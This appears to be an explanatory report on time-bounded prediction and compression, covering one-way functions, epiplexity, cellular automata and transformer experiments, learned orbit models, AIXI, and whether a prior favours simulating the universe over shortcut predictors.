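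For this task, answering n for every n-bit string is nearly always correct to within a few bits. An efficient algorithm that did only slightly better could be used to invert every supposed one-way function, which would break the cryptography that depends on them. *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) gives a similar equivalence for compression. One-way functions exist if and only if some source that is easy to sample is hard, on average, to compress almost optimally.

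Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, identified which sources allow fast prediction, without any assumption about one-way functions. They divide the data into short blocks and describe each block with a fast program that may consult the earlier ones. An efficient next-bit predictor exists exactly when the total length of these programs barely exceeds the source's entropy, the average number of bits of real randomness in its output. A secure generator fails this condition. Its whole output has a fast description of c + k bits, but no fast program can recover the seed from the earlier blocks, so each block's program would have to include the seed again. With 100-bit blocks and a 128-bit seed, storing each block directly takes fewer bits than storing the seed, and the total comes to nearly n.

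The same gap appears for infinite sequences. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) studies a measure of information based on how well polynomial-time gamblers can bet on the next bit. If one-way functions exist, the lengths of the shortest fast descriptions don't determine this measure.

The 2025 paper also describes one polynomial-time algorithm that predicts next bits to any fixed accuracy whenever some efficient algorithm can. Somebody could program it today, though it would probably be far too slow to use. On the output of a secure generator, it would do no better than any other efficient algorithm.

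Hirahara and Nanashima's stronger theorem covers every efficient source with a short program, instead of most sources drawn at random, but it needs a stronger assumption: the algorithm for K^t may sometimes return no answer, but never a wrong one. Nobody knows whether an algorithm that makes undetected errors on a few strings can always be turned into one that reports its failures. So no one has ruled out that cryptography is impossible and yet some efficient sources can't be predicted efficiently.

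### What nobody has proved

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022) points out that no function that ciphers now rely on has been proved to be one-way either. The evidence that these functions are one-way is that many people have tried to break them and failed. Such evidence has misled people before. Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) called the Vigenère cipher "unbreakable" in 1868, five years after Friedrich Kasiski had broken it.

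Levin constructed a specific function in 1985 that is one-way if any function is, so only a proof that it is one-way is missing. The function reads the first few bits of its input as a short program and runs that program on the rest. If some program computes a one-way function, a random input begins with that program often enough to make the whole function hard to invert.

A proof that secure generators exist would also show that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems with easily checked solutions are not easy to solve. It is easy to check that a seed fits the data, so if P equalled NP, finding the seed would take only polynomial time and no generator would be secure. Whether P equals NP was still unknown in late November 2026, according to Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026). Proving that they differ would not be enough to show that secure generators exist, because a problem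 can be hard in rare cases and easy in typical ones. Even hardness in typical cases may not be enough. Nobody has ruled out "Pessiland", Russell Impagliazzo's name for a world in which some such problems are hard on average but one-way functions, which secure generators require, don't exist.

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about search. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that hundreds of studies rely on it. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, verified a slightly weaker form of OpenAI's result that still refutes the hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of making a list of simple logical conditions true all at once. The new algorithms solve it in less than exponential time, but not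 in polynomial time, and secure generators require only that no polynomial-time attack exists. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that OpenAI checked for consequences and was reasonably sure that the result breaks no encryption. One possible reason is that rewriting the search for a 128-bit seed as a 3-SAT problem takes a variable for nearly every logic gate in the cipher, or tens of thousands in total, so even a large saving in the exponent can leave more work than trying 2^128 seeds. The disproof is still a reason not to treat a long-standing hardness assumption as a fact.

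An attack that breaks one generator may not work on others. A large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly, which would break generators based on factoring, but nobody knows a comparable attack on generators based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

Even a proof that one-way functions don't exist might not help a searcher find a particular seed, because all these theorems describe how the work grows as seeds get longer. An attack that takes k^20 steps for a k-bit seed is polynomial, but for a 128-bit seed it takes 2^140 steps, about 4,000 times the number of possible seeds.

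## Cellular automata seen by an observer with limited time

A pseudorandom generator runs quickly, and the hard part is finding its seed. With a cellular automaton, an observer may know the rule and the starting pattern exactly and still lack the time to compute its later states. A program that must predict those states sooner has to rely on regularities in the patterns, and describing those can take far more bits than describing the rule.

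### Short rules with long histories

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change state at once, each according to its neighbours. In an elementary automaton the cells form a row, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next state depends on itself and the cells to its left and right. Those three cells have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules. Stephen Wolfram, who classified them in the 1980s, numbered each rule by reading its eight bits as a binary number.

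- Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's state, so the whole row flips and moves one cell to the right at every step.
- Under rule 54, a cell flips whenever at least one neighbour is 1. Small patterns form, travel along the row and collide.
- Under rule 30, a cell becomes 1 if its left neighbour is 1 or at least one of the other two cells is, but not both. The result looks like noise.

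Conway's Game of Life, which became known in 1970, uses a flat grid where every cell has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. This rule can be specified in eighteen bits, yet it produces blocks that never change, blinkers that alternate between two shapes, five-cell gliders that move one cell diagonally every four steps, and guns that emit gliders forever. With suitable starting patterns, Life can run any computer program. Some computations provably can't be done much faster by another method, so no method can quickly compute the distant future of every board.

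### Logical depth

In 1988 Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, a measure for objects that are simple to describe but slow to produce. The depth of a string, for a margin of s bits, is the running time of the fastest program that prints the string and is at most s bits longer than the shortest one. A million zeros are shallow because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because their shortest program is little more than a copy of them. A Life board a trillion steps after a small starting pattern is probably deep, since the shortest program for it may be one that starts from that pattern and applies the rule a trillion times.

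A string's depth matters little under a logarithmic time penalty but a great deal under a hard time limit. Suppose a string's shortest program is 300 bits long, and the string's depth at a margin of 10,000 bits is 10^12 steps. By definition, every program that produces the string in fewer steps is more than 10,300 bits long.

### A two-part code with a time cap

Finzi and colleagues built a measure of structure on this kind of trade-off. They consider every program P that can, within T steps, compute the probability of any possible data set and also draw samples from its own distribution. The best of these programs minimises

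|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits, X is the random data and E is the average over the data. The second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the help of the program's probabilities. At the minimum, the first term is the epiplexity of X and the second is its time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity is thus the length of the best model that meets the cap, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to it.

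Coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program gives every string the same probability and no other program does better. The same is true of the output of a secure pseudorandom generator with a random seed. A simple repeating pattern has little entropy and little epiplexity.

An intermediate case is a Game of Life board of a million cells, where the task is to describe the board after a million steps, given its starting state. Both figures are invented. One program applies the rule at every step. Another skips ahead using a catalogue of gliders, other common objects and the outcomes of their collisions.

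| | Rule applied step by step | Catalogue of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | 300 bits | 50,000 bits |
| Correction bits | 0 | 20,000 |
| Running time | 10^13 steps | 10^8 steps |
| Total with a logarithmic time charge | about 343 bits | about 70,027 bits |
| Total with a cap of 10^9 steps | excluded | 70,000 bits |

With a logarithmic time penalty, the world program, a short but slow simulation, beats the catalogue, a long but fast predictor, by almost 70,000 bits. With a cap of 10^9 steps, the catalogue wins, and the data have an epiplexity of 50,000 bits. Raising the cap to 10^13 steps reduces the epiplexity to 300 bits.

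But speed doesn't always require a long program. Bill Gosper's Hashlife algorithm, published in 1984, runs Life exactly, but it stores the future of each block of cells and reuses it whenever the same block recurs. On very regular patterns it can jump ahead by enormous numbers of steps. Building up these results during the run takes time and memory but doesn't make the program longer. On a disordered board few large blocks recur, so the gain is much smaller.

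The definition covers random sources rather than single strings because of a problem with an older measure, sophistication, which divides the shortest description of one string into a model and the remaining details. Finzi and colleagues show that adding a time limit makes this division meaningless. One small program that runs any other program, and stops it at the deadline, can then serve as the "model" for every string, and everything else counts as detail.

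### Measuring the length of a network

Nobody can search all programs under a time cap, so Finzi and colleagues search among transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. They encode a network's training run, which a recipient can replay to obtain the same network, because writing out the parameters would greatly overstate the information in it. The cap applies to the total operations for training the network and encoding the data with it. For a network with N parameters, training on D tokens (the units of data it reads) takes about 6ND operations, and encoding M tokens of data takes about 2NM more.

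The quicker of their two estimates uses the loss curve, which records bits per token during training. The network's estimated length is the area under the curve and above its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 3 bits to 2 over a million tokens and then stays flat, the estimate is 500,000 bits. Random data give almost no area because the loss never falls, and trivial data give little because it falls at once. The estimate is a heuristic because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and the result may not be a bound.

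*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter method. A student network generates numbered batches of candidate training data, using a pseudorandom generator with a public seed. A teacher network, usually trained on real data, picks one batch so that the chosen batches follow the teacher's distribution. The student trains on that batch and the process repeats. The list of chosen numbers is enough to rebuild the student. Recording each choice takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, which measures how much their probabilities differ. Picking the batches could require a number of candidates exponential in that divergence, so the experiments train the student directly on the teacher's samples and add up the divergences.

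Qiu and colleagues found that, for networks of 100 million parameters trained on two billion tokens, this code takes one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than a code for the training data. At a fixed loss, larger networks had shorter codes, so a network's parameter count is a poor guide to its length as a program. The method still overestimates that length, because it includes information that the student learned and later forgot.

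Both papers rank text above images. With a cap of 6 × 10^18 operations, Finzi and colleagues found that text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images, whose information was more than 99% random. They also derive a formula for epiplexity with unlimited computing power from published scaling laws, which relate a network's loss to its size and training data. With their constants, the formula gives about 90 billion bits (11 gigabytes) for a trillion tokens of text and about 5 billion bits for a trillion tokens of 32-by-32-pixel images. These figures use the area under the loss curve, which usually gives results several times higher than the stricter method.

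### Jumping 48 steps ahead

In their main experiment on automata, Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to read a row of 64 cells and output the row 48 steps later. They first ran each automaton for 1,000 steps from a random row to let any short-lived initial behaviour pass. The networks had one to nine layers and widths from 16 to 512, or very roughly 3,000 to 28 million parameters. The data to encode was 100 million output cells, or about 1.6 million rows.

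The networks soon learned rule 15 perfectly, so its entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30 the loss did not fall, so the entropy was as high as possible and the epiplexity was close to zero. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling throughout training, which gave moderate entropy and high epiplexity. For the same type of network, three eight-bit rules therefore produced data that was trivial, effectively random and richly structured, respectively.

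A rough count, not in the paper, shows that these values can't be the epiplexities in the definition. Applying a rule for 48 steps to 64 cells takes 3,072 table look-ups, so all 1.6 million rows take about five billion. Running even the smallest network over 100 million cells takes about 600 billion operations. A short program that applies the rule would fit under any of these caps and make no errors, so the true epiplexity of all three data sets is probably no more than a few hundred bits. The experiment measures only how much a transformer has to store if it can't write down the rows in between. Finzi and colleagues list the restriction to one architecture among their sources of error and expect such errors to be minor in most cases, but for automata this restriction changes the answer.

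### Writing down the steps in between

A second experiment, which ran rule 54 for 64 steps, removed that restriction for some of the networks. One group output the final row directly, while others first output intermediate rows at regular intervals, dividing the run into 2, 4, 8 or 16 jumps. The extra cells counted towards both the running time and the code length. The networks had up to 32 layers, widths of up to 128 and up to roughly six million parameters.

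With little computing power, the direct networks gave the shortest total description, and their epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Above a certain threshold, the networks with 16 jumps gave a shorter description, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Dividing the run into 2, 4 or 8 jumps never helped.

The number of cells that each jump depends on may explain this. After k steps, a cell's state depends on 2k + 1 cells of the earlier row. A four-step jump depends on nine cells, which have only 512 possible combinations, and a network can learn those as a table. An eight-step jump depends on 17 cells, which have 131,072 combinations. The direct jump depends on the entire row.

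Finzi and colleagues conclude that the direct networks can't run the rule far enough, so they learn gliders and what happens when gliders collide. The networks' models are therefore longer than the rule that generated the data. The conclusion is plausible, since other researchers have catalogued the gliders of rule 54 and their collisions. But Finzi and colleagues measured code lengths and did not examine the networks' internals, so the experiment doesn't show which patterns the networks had learned.

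The paper turns the idea into a definition of emergence that compares two observers, one with a much tighter time cap than the other. A system is emergent if their best models of a single step differ in length by no more than a constant, but the observer with the tighter cap needs a longer model for many steps, and the difference grows without limit as the grid gets larger. Nobody has proved that Life meets this definition, but its catalogue of useful objects appears to grow with the board, since two gliders alone can collide in more than seventy ways.

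In chess, similarly, a short program can play perfectly by searching every line of play to its end, but this takes time exponential in the size of the board. DeepMind's AlphaZero plays extremely well in far less time, but its network has tens of millions of parameters. A short training program produced that network from the rules of chess alone, so if the time limit were long enough to include the training, that program would count as the model and the epiplexity would be small again.

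The same applies to Life, where a short program could simulate practice boards, train a network on them and use the network on the real boards. The catalogue adds to the program's length only if the time cap rules out both this approach and running the rule. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a related point about simulated market crises, whose epiplexity can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code.

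In chaotic systems, an observer can also lose track of the starting state. The Lorenz system is a simple three-equation model of convection in which small differences grow exponentially. Finzi and colleagues trained a network to predict its state from a start given to 10 bits of precision per coordinate. About 1.4 bits are lost in each Lyapunov time, the period in which a small difference grows by a factor of 2.7, so the start is of little help after about seven Lyapunov times. At 30 Lyapunov times, the network did no better than one given no starting state. However, it learned the butterfly-shaped distribution of the system's states reasonably well. A short program could obtain the same distribution by simulating many different starts, but it would take a long time to run.

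### The smallest generator and the smallest predictor

A program that only has to produce data can choose the hidden values first and compute the data from them, but one that has to give the probability of the next symbol must infer the hidden values from the data. Computational mechanics, a theory of patterns in time series that James Crutchfield and colleagues developed, provides exact examples of this difference.

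One generator has two hidden states, A and B. In A, it always prints 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal chance. In B, it either prints 1 and stays or prints 0 and returns to A, also with equal chance. A predictor receives only the printed bits. After a 0, the generator is certainly in A. After n ones in a row, the probability that the next bit is 0 is n/(2(n+1)), which is 1/4 after a single 1, 1/3 after two and 3/8 after three. These probabilities all differ, so an exact predictor needs infinitely many states, one for each possible length of run. On average, the generator's current state holds one bit of information, and the predictor's holds about 2.7 bits.

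However, a predictor can have a short program even if it has many states, and this one needs only a counter and a short formula. A program that contains the generator can compute the right probabilities by trying all the hidden values. Without a time limit, the shortest predictor is therefore at most a constant number of bits longer than the generator. It can be much longer only if there isn't time to try all the hidden values.

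Finzi and colleagues tested this by hiding the first h cells of an automaton's 32-cell starting row, with h ranging from 0 to 5. A network read the remaining cells and predicted the row after four steps of rule 30. Its loss eventually fell to h bits, the lowest possible value, but the computing power needed to get there grew exponentially with h. The epiplexity also rose with h, although hiding a cell barely lengthens the generating program.

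They also used an eight-symbol Markov chain, in which each symbol's probabilities depend only on the symbol before it. The networks received all, part or none of the chain's table of probabilities, and epiplexity was highest when they received part. A network given only part of the table has to learn both to read the entries it has and to estimate the others from the sequence, while the generator only reads the table.

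Based on these cases, Finzi and colleagues conjecture that the best predictor under a time cap can exceed the generator's length by any amount, even when the predictor is allowed to run longer than the generator. They have proved a much weaker result, which is that if one-way functions exist, some sources have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length. That logarithm is only about 20 for a million bits of data. The proof also does not identify any such source.

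### How much structure, and of what kind

Epiplexity measures a model's length but not what the model describes. *Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) examines this limit in Zhang and Levin's faster approximation of epiplexity, which researchers can use as a training objective. The approximation fits a linear predictor to a network's outputs and gives a high score if the predictor's weights are large and spread evenly over many directions.

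Their counterexample uses three independent random signs, t, a and b, and the task is to report t. One network outputs t and a, and another outputs a and b. Both get exactly the same score, even though t can be read directly from the first network's output and can only be guessed from the second's.

Among image networks trained on the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet, the one with the most evenly spread outputs let a simple classifier identify 7.0% of images correctly. Another network's outputs were much easier to predict, with an error reduction of 84% against 19% for the first, but the classifier identified only 3.3% of images from them. These accuracies are very low, and each method had only two training runs, so the experiment is weak evidence about what happens in practice. The counterexample is proved, but it concerns the approximation of epiplexity, not epiplexity itself.

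### A network trained on orbits

Finding out whether an accurate predictor contains the process behind its data requires testing for that process directly. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton explained the ellipse by a force that pulls the planet towards the sun at every moment. In this report's terms, a program that fits ellipses is a predictor program, and one that computes the force step by step is a world program.

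Vafa and colleagues simulated many solar systems under Newton's laws and trained a transformer the size of GPT-2 on 20 billion tokens of planetary positions. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data. They then fine-tuned it on a small sample of a new task to see how it would generalize. If the new task is to predict the force on a planet, a network that had learned Newton's law should need few examples.

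It predicted the wrong forces. A program that searches for formulas to fit those forces found laws that bore no resemblance to Newton's, and it found different laws for different samples of solar systems.

The general form of the test uses many small artificial tasks. In a board game, for example, the experimenters label each board position 0 or 1 at random, train the network on a few labelled games and look at its answers for the rest. Games that lead to the same position should get the same answer, and games that lead to different positions should often get different ones. In Othello, networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, which is what a next-move predictor needs, rather than by the position itself.

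The orbit result shows that a network can predict accurately without learning a world program, but predicting this data hardly required one. The simulation leaves out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet follows an ellipse around its sun. A program that fits the ellipse can predict the orbit indefinitely without computing a force. Data in which the planets noticeably disturb each other's orbits would have been harder for such a program to predict.

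In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied that the failure came from how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins had no more in common than distant ones. In the trained network, the best linear readout explained only 86% of the variation in position, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. Without accurate positions, a network can hardly compute distances or a force that depends on them. In a simpler test with waves, Liu and colleagues fitted a law in which cutting the number of bins to an eighth reduces the unexplained variation about sixteenfold.

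They therefore gave their networks plain numerical coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up. These networks learned to fit ellipses. The last change was to limit how many past positions a network could use. With many past positions it still fit ellipses, but with only the most recent ones it developed an internal representation of the force.

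Over short time steps, Newton's laws can be used to predict the next position in an orbit from only the last two, while fitting an ellipse works best with a long piece of the orbit. Restricting the past data therefore excluded the curve-fitter and left the simulation. A cap on running time has the opposite effect in Life, where it excludes the simulation and leaves the catalogue. Liu and colleagues knew which law they wanted and chose a restriction that suits it. It would be much harder to tell which restriction favours the world program for a process whose laws nobody knows.

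## A camera feed in our universe

The process that generates a video camera's data is the whole physical universe. Physicists know its laws well enough to estimate how long a program for them would be and how many steps it would need to get from the Big Bang to the camera. Whether a prior gives this program more weight than a shortcut also bears on the argument about superintelligence that a good enough predictor has to simulate entire worlds. That argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent.

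### An agent that weighs every environment

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes AIXI as an agent that acts in cycles. In each cycle the agent sends an action to its environment and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent doesn't know the environment, so the definition covers every program that reads actions and answers with observations and rewards. Programs that contradict the record so far drop out. Each remaining program q of length ℓ(q) gets the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), as in the Solomonoff prior. AIXI then follows the policy p that maximises

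Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(p, q), summed over the remaining programs q,

where V(p, q) is the total reward that p collects from q up to some chosen last cycle.

Suppose that only two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 12. In the 10-bit program, going left earns 1 and going right earns nothing. In the 12-bit program, left earns nothing and right earns 5. The shorter program has four times the weight, so left scores 4 × 1 = 4, right scores 1 × 5 = 5, and AIXI goes right. A search for the shortest program would have returned the 10-bit one, under which left is better.

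This calculation uses only each program's length and the observations and rewards it predicts. A program that simulates atoms and a program that looks up its answers in a table therefore affect AIXI's choice in the same way if they are equally long and respond the same way to every action.

Like M, AIXI is uncomputable. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) therefore calls AIXI a formal definition rather than an algorithm.

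### AIXItl, the version with limits

Hutter first considered an agent that keeps only environment programs of at most l bits that answer within t steps. Choosing its actions takes about 2^l times as long as brute-force planning for a single known environment. Hutter dismissed the agent as useless in practice. In chess, for example, it is guaranteed to outplay only opponents that search by brute force within time t, and they play badly.

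AIXItl puts the limits on the agents instead. Its candidates are programs that name an action in each cycle, together with an estimate of the reward to come. A candidate overrates itself if its estimate exceeds the reward that AIXI's own weights would lead one to expect from it. AIXItl works as follows:

1. Write out all strings of a chosen length, and keep those that prove that some candidate never overrates itself.
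2. Discard every candidate longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining candidates for t steps. Any candidate that hasn't answered by then gets an estimate of zero.
4. Take the action that comes with the highest estimate, receive the next observation and reward, and go back to step 3.

Each cycle takes on the order of 2^l × t steps, after a set-up whose duration is exponential in proof length. Hutter proved that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any candidate within the limits that has a short enough proof. An agent that acts well but can't justify its actions with such a proof might still do better.

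The candidates are ways of acting and need not contain a model of the world. Their estimates refer to the expected reward over all environments, including those that take extremely long to run. But as Hutter points out, one can prove a lower bound on that reward without running the slow programs. If a long, fast program is provably equivalent to a short, slow one, a proof can account for the slow program without executing it.

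### The claim that intelligence is simulation

In 2010 a contributor to an internet forum argued that AIXI shows what intelligence is. AIXI predicts using all the programs that fit its data, including a short program for our universe. The contributor inferred that the best way to predict is to simulate the universe. On this view, minds approach that ideal as they gain computing power, so whatever their goals, they will run increasingly accurate simulations, eventually with conscious inhabitants. The contributor concluded that such minds would create a great many worlds and that we almost certainly live in one of them.

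A commenter replied that after an intelligence explosion almost nobody will need to run a program to learn about it. One can know that a chess program will follow the rules and win without knowing all its future moves. A model of causes and effects can predict the properties that matter and leave out the rest. To demonstrate this, the commenter wrote a program that adds up a list of numbers, never ran it, and offered ten dollars for an input that makes it fail. Another reader promptly found one, a list that loops back on itself. But that reader hadn't run the program either, so people can still learn a good deal about programs by reading them.

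The original contributor answered that no general method predicts the complete output of an arbitrary program faster than running it, and that anyone with a perfect copy of a rival's chess program can beat the rival by trying moves on the copy. Both points are sound, and they show that simulation is sometimes useful and sometimes unavoidable. But the argument depends on the stronger premise that good decisions require complete predictions. That premise doesn't follow from AIXI, which ranks policies by expected reward.

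The step from AIXI to minds with limited computing power is also weak. The 2010 argument relied on the time-limited version, AIXItl, also being optimal. AIXItl is optimal in a restricted sense, but the agent it selects need not simulate anything.

### A crackpot with a camera

In a 2012 forum debate, participants discussed how a reasoner behaves when it can't simulate the universe. One of them assumed a limit that sounds generous, since it only rules out running vast numbers of simulations that start at the Big Bang and follow every quark. Under that limit, the reasoner can't test a fundamental theory by computing what its camera should show, and it has to predict people without knowing what goes on inside their heads.

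The participant expected it to resemble a crackpot scientist who clings to a simple theory and blames contrary data on errors or conspiracies. It might even become religious. A model of the human mind is long, but a reasoner that already has one for predicting people needs only a few more bits to reuse it to explain living things as the work of a designer.

Another participant replied that people who say what AIXI would do usually mean the ideal, uncomputable construct, and agreed that the behaviour of a bounded version is a difficult open problem. The crackpot charge doesn't hold against the ideal. A program that treats its wrong predictions as errors in the data needs extra bits to correct each one. If the crackpot's theory is a million bits shorter than the true one and each correction takes 20 bits, 50,000 wrong predictions erase that advantage.

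The two also disagreed about the choice of universal machine, which can favour one theory over another by a factor of 2^1000. One thought this would cause trouble in practice. The other expected the ideal agent to overcome the handicap soon after it started receiving sensory input, before it could make an important mistake. The arithmetic supports the second view. An uncompressed high-definition camera produces about 4 billion bits a second, so a theory that gains a thousandth of a bit on its rival with each one makes up the 1,000-bit handicap in a quarter of a millisecond.

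But one early mistake can lose an agent all future reward. Hutter describes two environments in which the first action leads either to heaven, with full reward forever, or to hell, with none. The environments differ only in which action leads where, so no agent that starts without knowing which one it is in can do well in both.

Hutter also uses RSA encryption to show how far the ideal and the bounded agent can differ. AIXI can break it easily, because the function that decrypts a message has a short description and takes very little data to learn. AIXItl would have to factor the key first, and no practical amount of set-up time is enough for that.

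The crackpot charge has some force against a reasoner with a hard time cap. The cap excludes the true theory, and no amount of data can restore it. Each wrong prediction still counts against the winning program, so it can't ignore evidence. But it can predict well while containing false physics, as the transformer trained on planetary orbits did.

### The laws and the camera's position

Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, divides a world program for a camera into two parts. One generates the universe, coded as a long string of bits. The other reads the camera's record off that string, so it has to specify where the camera is, which way it points and how it turns light into data. Of all the pairs that reproduce the record, Hutter selects the one with the smallest total length.

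The second part, which locates the data in the program's output, has to be counted because otherwise one very short program would describe any finite data. A program that prints the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on as one endless string produces every finite string somewhere in its output, including a complete film of our universe. But specifying where the film begins takes about as many bits as the film itself.

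In a universe with compact laws, specifying a position takes far fewer bits. Hutter imagines sorting all the stars that have ever existed by date of birth. There are very roughly 3 × 10^22 of them, so specifying the sun's place in the list takes 75 bits. Picking out the earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person among seven billion takes another 33. Coordinates would also work, and would take about 360 bits to specify a point in the observable universe to the nearest centimetre and millisecond (this calculation is not in Hutter's paper).

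The same calculation applies to older theories. The geocentric model describes the sky roughly as it looks from the earth, so turning it into astronomical tables takes little code. The heliocentric model needs extra code to change coordinates, which is worth including only if the model is simpler by more than the length of that code or makes fewer errors. Hutter accounts for errors by adding correction bits to the total length.

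Hutter guesses that a program for the laws themselves, the standard model of particle physics plus gravity, would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes. The shortest such program might be a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits. Running time doesn't matter in this scheme. Hutter calls the quantum theory of light and matter a computational nightmare, but says this doesn't affect its standing as a theory.

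### Four hundred bits for the history of the universe

Calculating a logarithmic time penalty requires an estimate of how many steps the universe takes. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* starts from a theorem that limits a physical system's operations per second in proportion to its energy. Applied to all the matter within our cosmic horizon since the Big Bang, the theorem allows about 10^120 operations. These operations act on about 10^90 bits, or 10^120 bits if gravity can also store information.

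According to Lloyd, these figures are also lower limits on the resources needed to simulate the universe on a quantum computer. The base-2 logarithm of 10^120 is about 400. If the estimate were wrong by a factor of 100, the time charge would change by only about 7 bits.

We can compare two programs on a quantum reference machine. The world program has 5,000 bits for the laws and initial state, 600 bits for the camera's position and the reading instructions, and a time charge of 400 bits. The predictor program has 2,000 bits and a time charge of 40 bits, for about a trillion steps. Its forecasts are slightly worse, losing an extra 0.001 bit for every bit the camera records. All these figures are assumptions except the 400. Noise in the picture that neither program can predict adds the same amount to both totals, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

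The world program starts at 6,000 bits and the predictor at 2,040, a difference of 3,960 bits. The predictor's correction bits make up this difference after about 4 million bits of data, which the high-definition camera records in a millisecond. From then on, the world program has more weight.

Longer laws make little difference. With Hutter's 16,000 bits for the laws, the world program takes the lead after about 15 million bits of data. With a megabyte of code, it does so after about 8 billion bits, or two seconds of video.

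The time penalty for 14 billion years is only 400 bits, which is also why the program starts at the Big Bang. Starting yesterday would reduce the penalty by about 40 bits, but the program would then have to specify yesterday's state of the world. The air in a single room contains about 10^27 molecules, and the program would need many bits to record each one's position and velocity precisely enough to continue the simulation.

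The 600 bits for the position are probably too few, because Hutter sets chance aside when counting the bits for the sun and the earth. Quantum theory gives only probabilities, so the laws don't determine that our sun exists, let alone a particular camera. A world program also needs bits to specify the chance events that led to this camera.

The predictor has to learn many of the same accidents from the feed, such as what cars look like, so some of these extra bits count against both programs. If a million extra bits counted against the world program alone, it would overtake the predictor a quarter of a second later. The world program would need about 10^16 extra bits for the predictor to stay ahead through 80 years of continuous recording.

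### The same sum on a classical machine

As with the speed prior, a classical reference machine makes the time charge for a quantum universe enormous, about 10^90 bits for 10^90 quantum bits. The predictor then has a lower total than the world program until the camera has recorded about 10^93 bits, which would take about 10^76 years. By Lloyd's figures, all the matter in the universe couldn't store that recording. Even a literal copy of the feed has a lower total than the world program until the feed is about 10^90 bits long.

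The table compares the possible rules, using the same assumed figures.

| Charge for time and reference machine | World program | Predictor before corrections | World program leads after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,600 bits | 2,000 bits | 3.6 million bits |
| Logarithmic, quantum machine | 6,000 bits | 2,040 bits | about 4 million bits |
| Logarithmic, length counted twice, quantum machine | 11,600 bits | 4,040 bits | about 3.8 million bits |
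| Logarithmic, classical machine | about 10^90 bits | 2,040 bits | about 10^93 bits |
| Logarithmic, length counted twice, classical machine | about 10^90 bits | 4,040 bits | about 5 × 10^92 bits |
| Hard cap below 10^120 steps | excluded | 2,000 bits | never |

S_Fast counts length twice, which doubles the penalty for both the laws and the predictor's corrections. The time penalty stays the same, so it matters half as much relative to length, and the world program starts to outweigh the predictor slightly sooner.

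A hard cap has the opposite effect. Any cap a real computer could meet is far below 10^120 steps. Lloyd estimated, erring on the high side, that all the world's computers together performed about 10^31 operations in the two years up to about 2001.

The 2,000-bit predictor wouldn't keep its lead under a cap either. Suppose adding a 10-billion-bit library of everyday objects halves the predictor's losses. After 20 trillion bits, or about an hour and a half of video, the bits saved equal the library's length. So under a cap, a long recording favours a long catalogue of emergent objects, as in the Game of Life.

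A classical machine with no cap could run an approximate simulation as a compromise. For example, quantum effects determine how strongly atoms bind, but a program can store these strengths as numbers and treat molecules as classical objects with random jolts. Suppose this program has 50,000 bits of rules, the same 600 bits for position and 400 for time, and a loss of one millionth of a bit per bit of data.

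The approximate simulation overtakes the short predictor after about 49 million bits and stays ahead of the exact simulation until about 10^96. Nobody has shown that a program with these figures exists for a whole universe, though chemists routinely use approximations of this kind. If one exists, a classical time penalty excludes the exact world in practice but still selects a rough version of it.

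### Whether the predictor keeps losing

All these crossing points depend on the predictor's rate of loss staying constant. A 2,000-bit program is 250 bytes, too short to hold many facts about streets or faces. A good predictor of that length would have to learn from the feed as it arrives, so that rate would fall.

Suppose it loses 1/√n of a bit on the nth bit of data. Its total loss after n bits is then about 2√n, which reaches 3,960 bits at about 4 million bits of data, as before. But on the classical machine, the crossing point moves from 10^93 bits to about 2.5 × 10^179. If the total loss levels off below 3,960 bits, the world program never takes the lead, even on the quantum machine.

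The predictor's loss can continue forever only if the camera shows something that takes more computation to predict than the predictor performs. A supercomputer's screen would be one example. It shows the results of month-long calculations, which a predictor with less computing time often has to guess. The world program gets them right because it simulates the supercomputer along with everything else.

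A camera on an empty beach would probably give the world program much less of an advantage over a predictor. Breaking waves are hard to predict mostly because tiny disturbances grow quickly, and where those disturbances are truly random, the world program can't predict the result either. So whether the prior favours a world program or a predictor can depend on the camera, even within the same universe.

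### What a superintelligence could run

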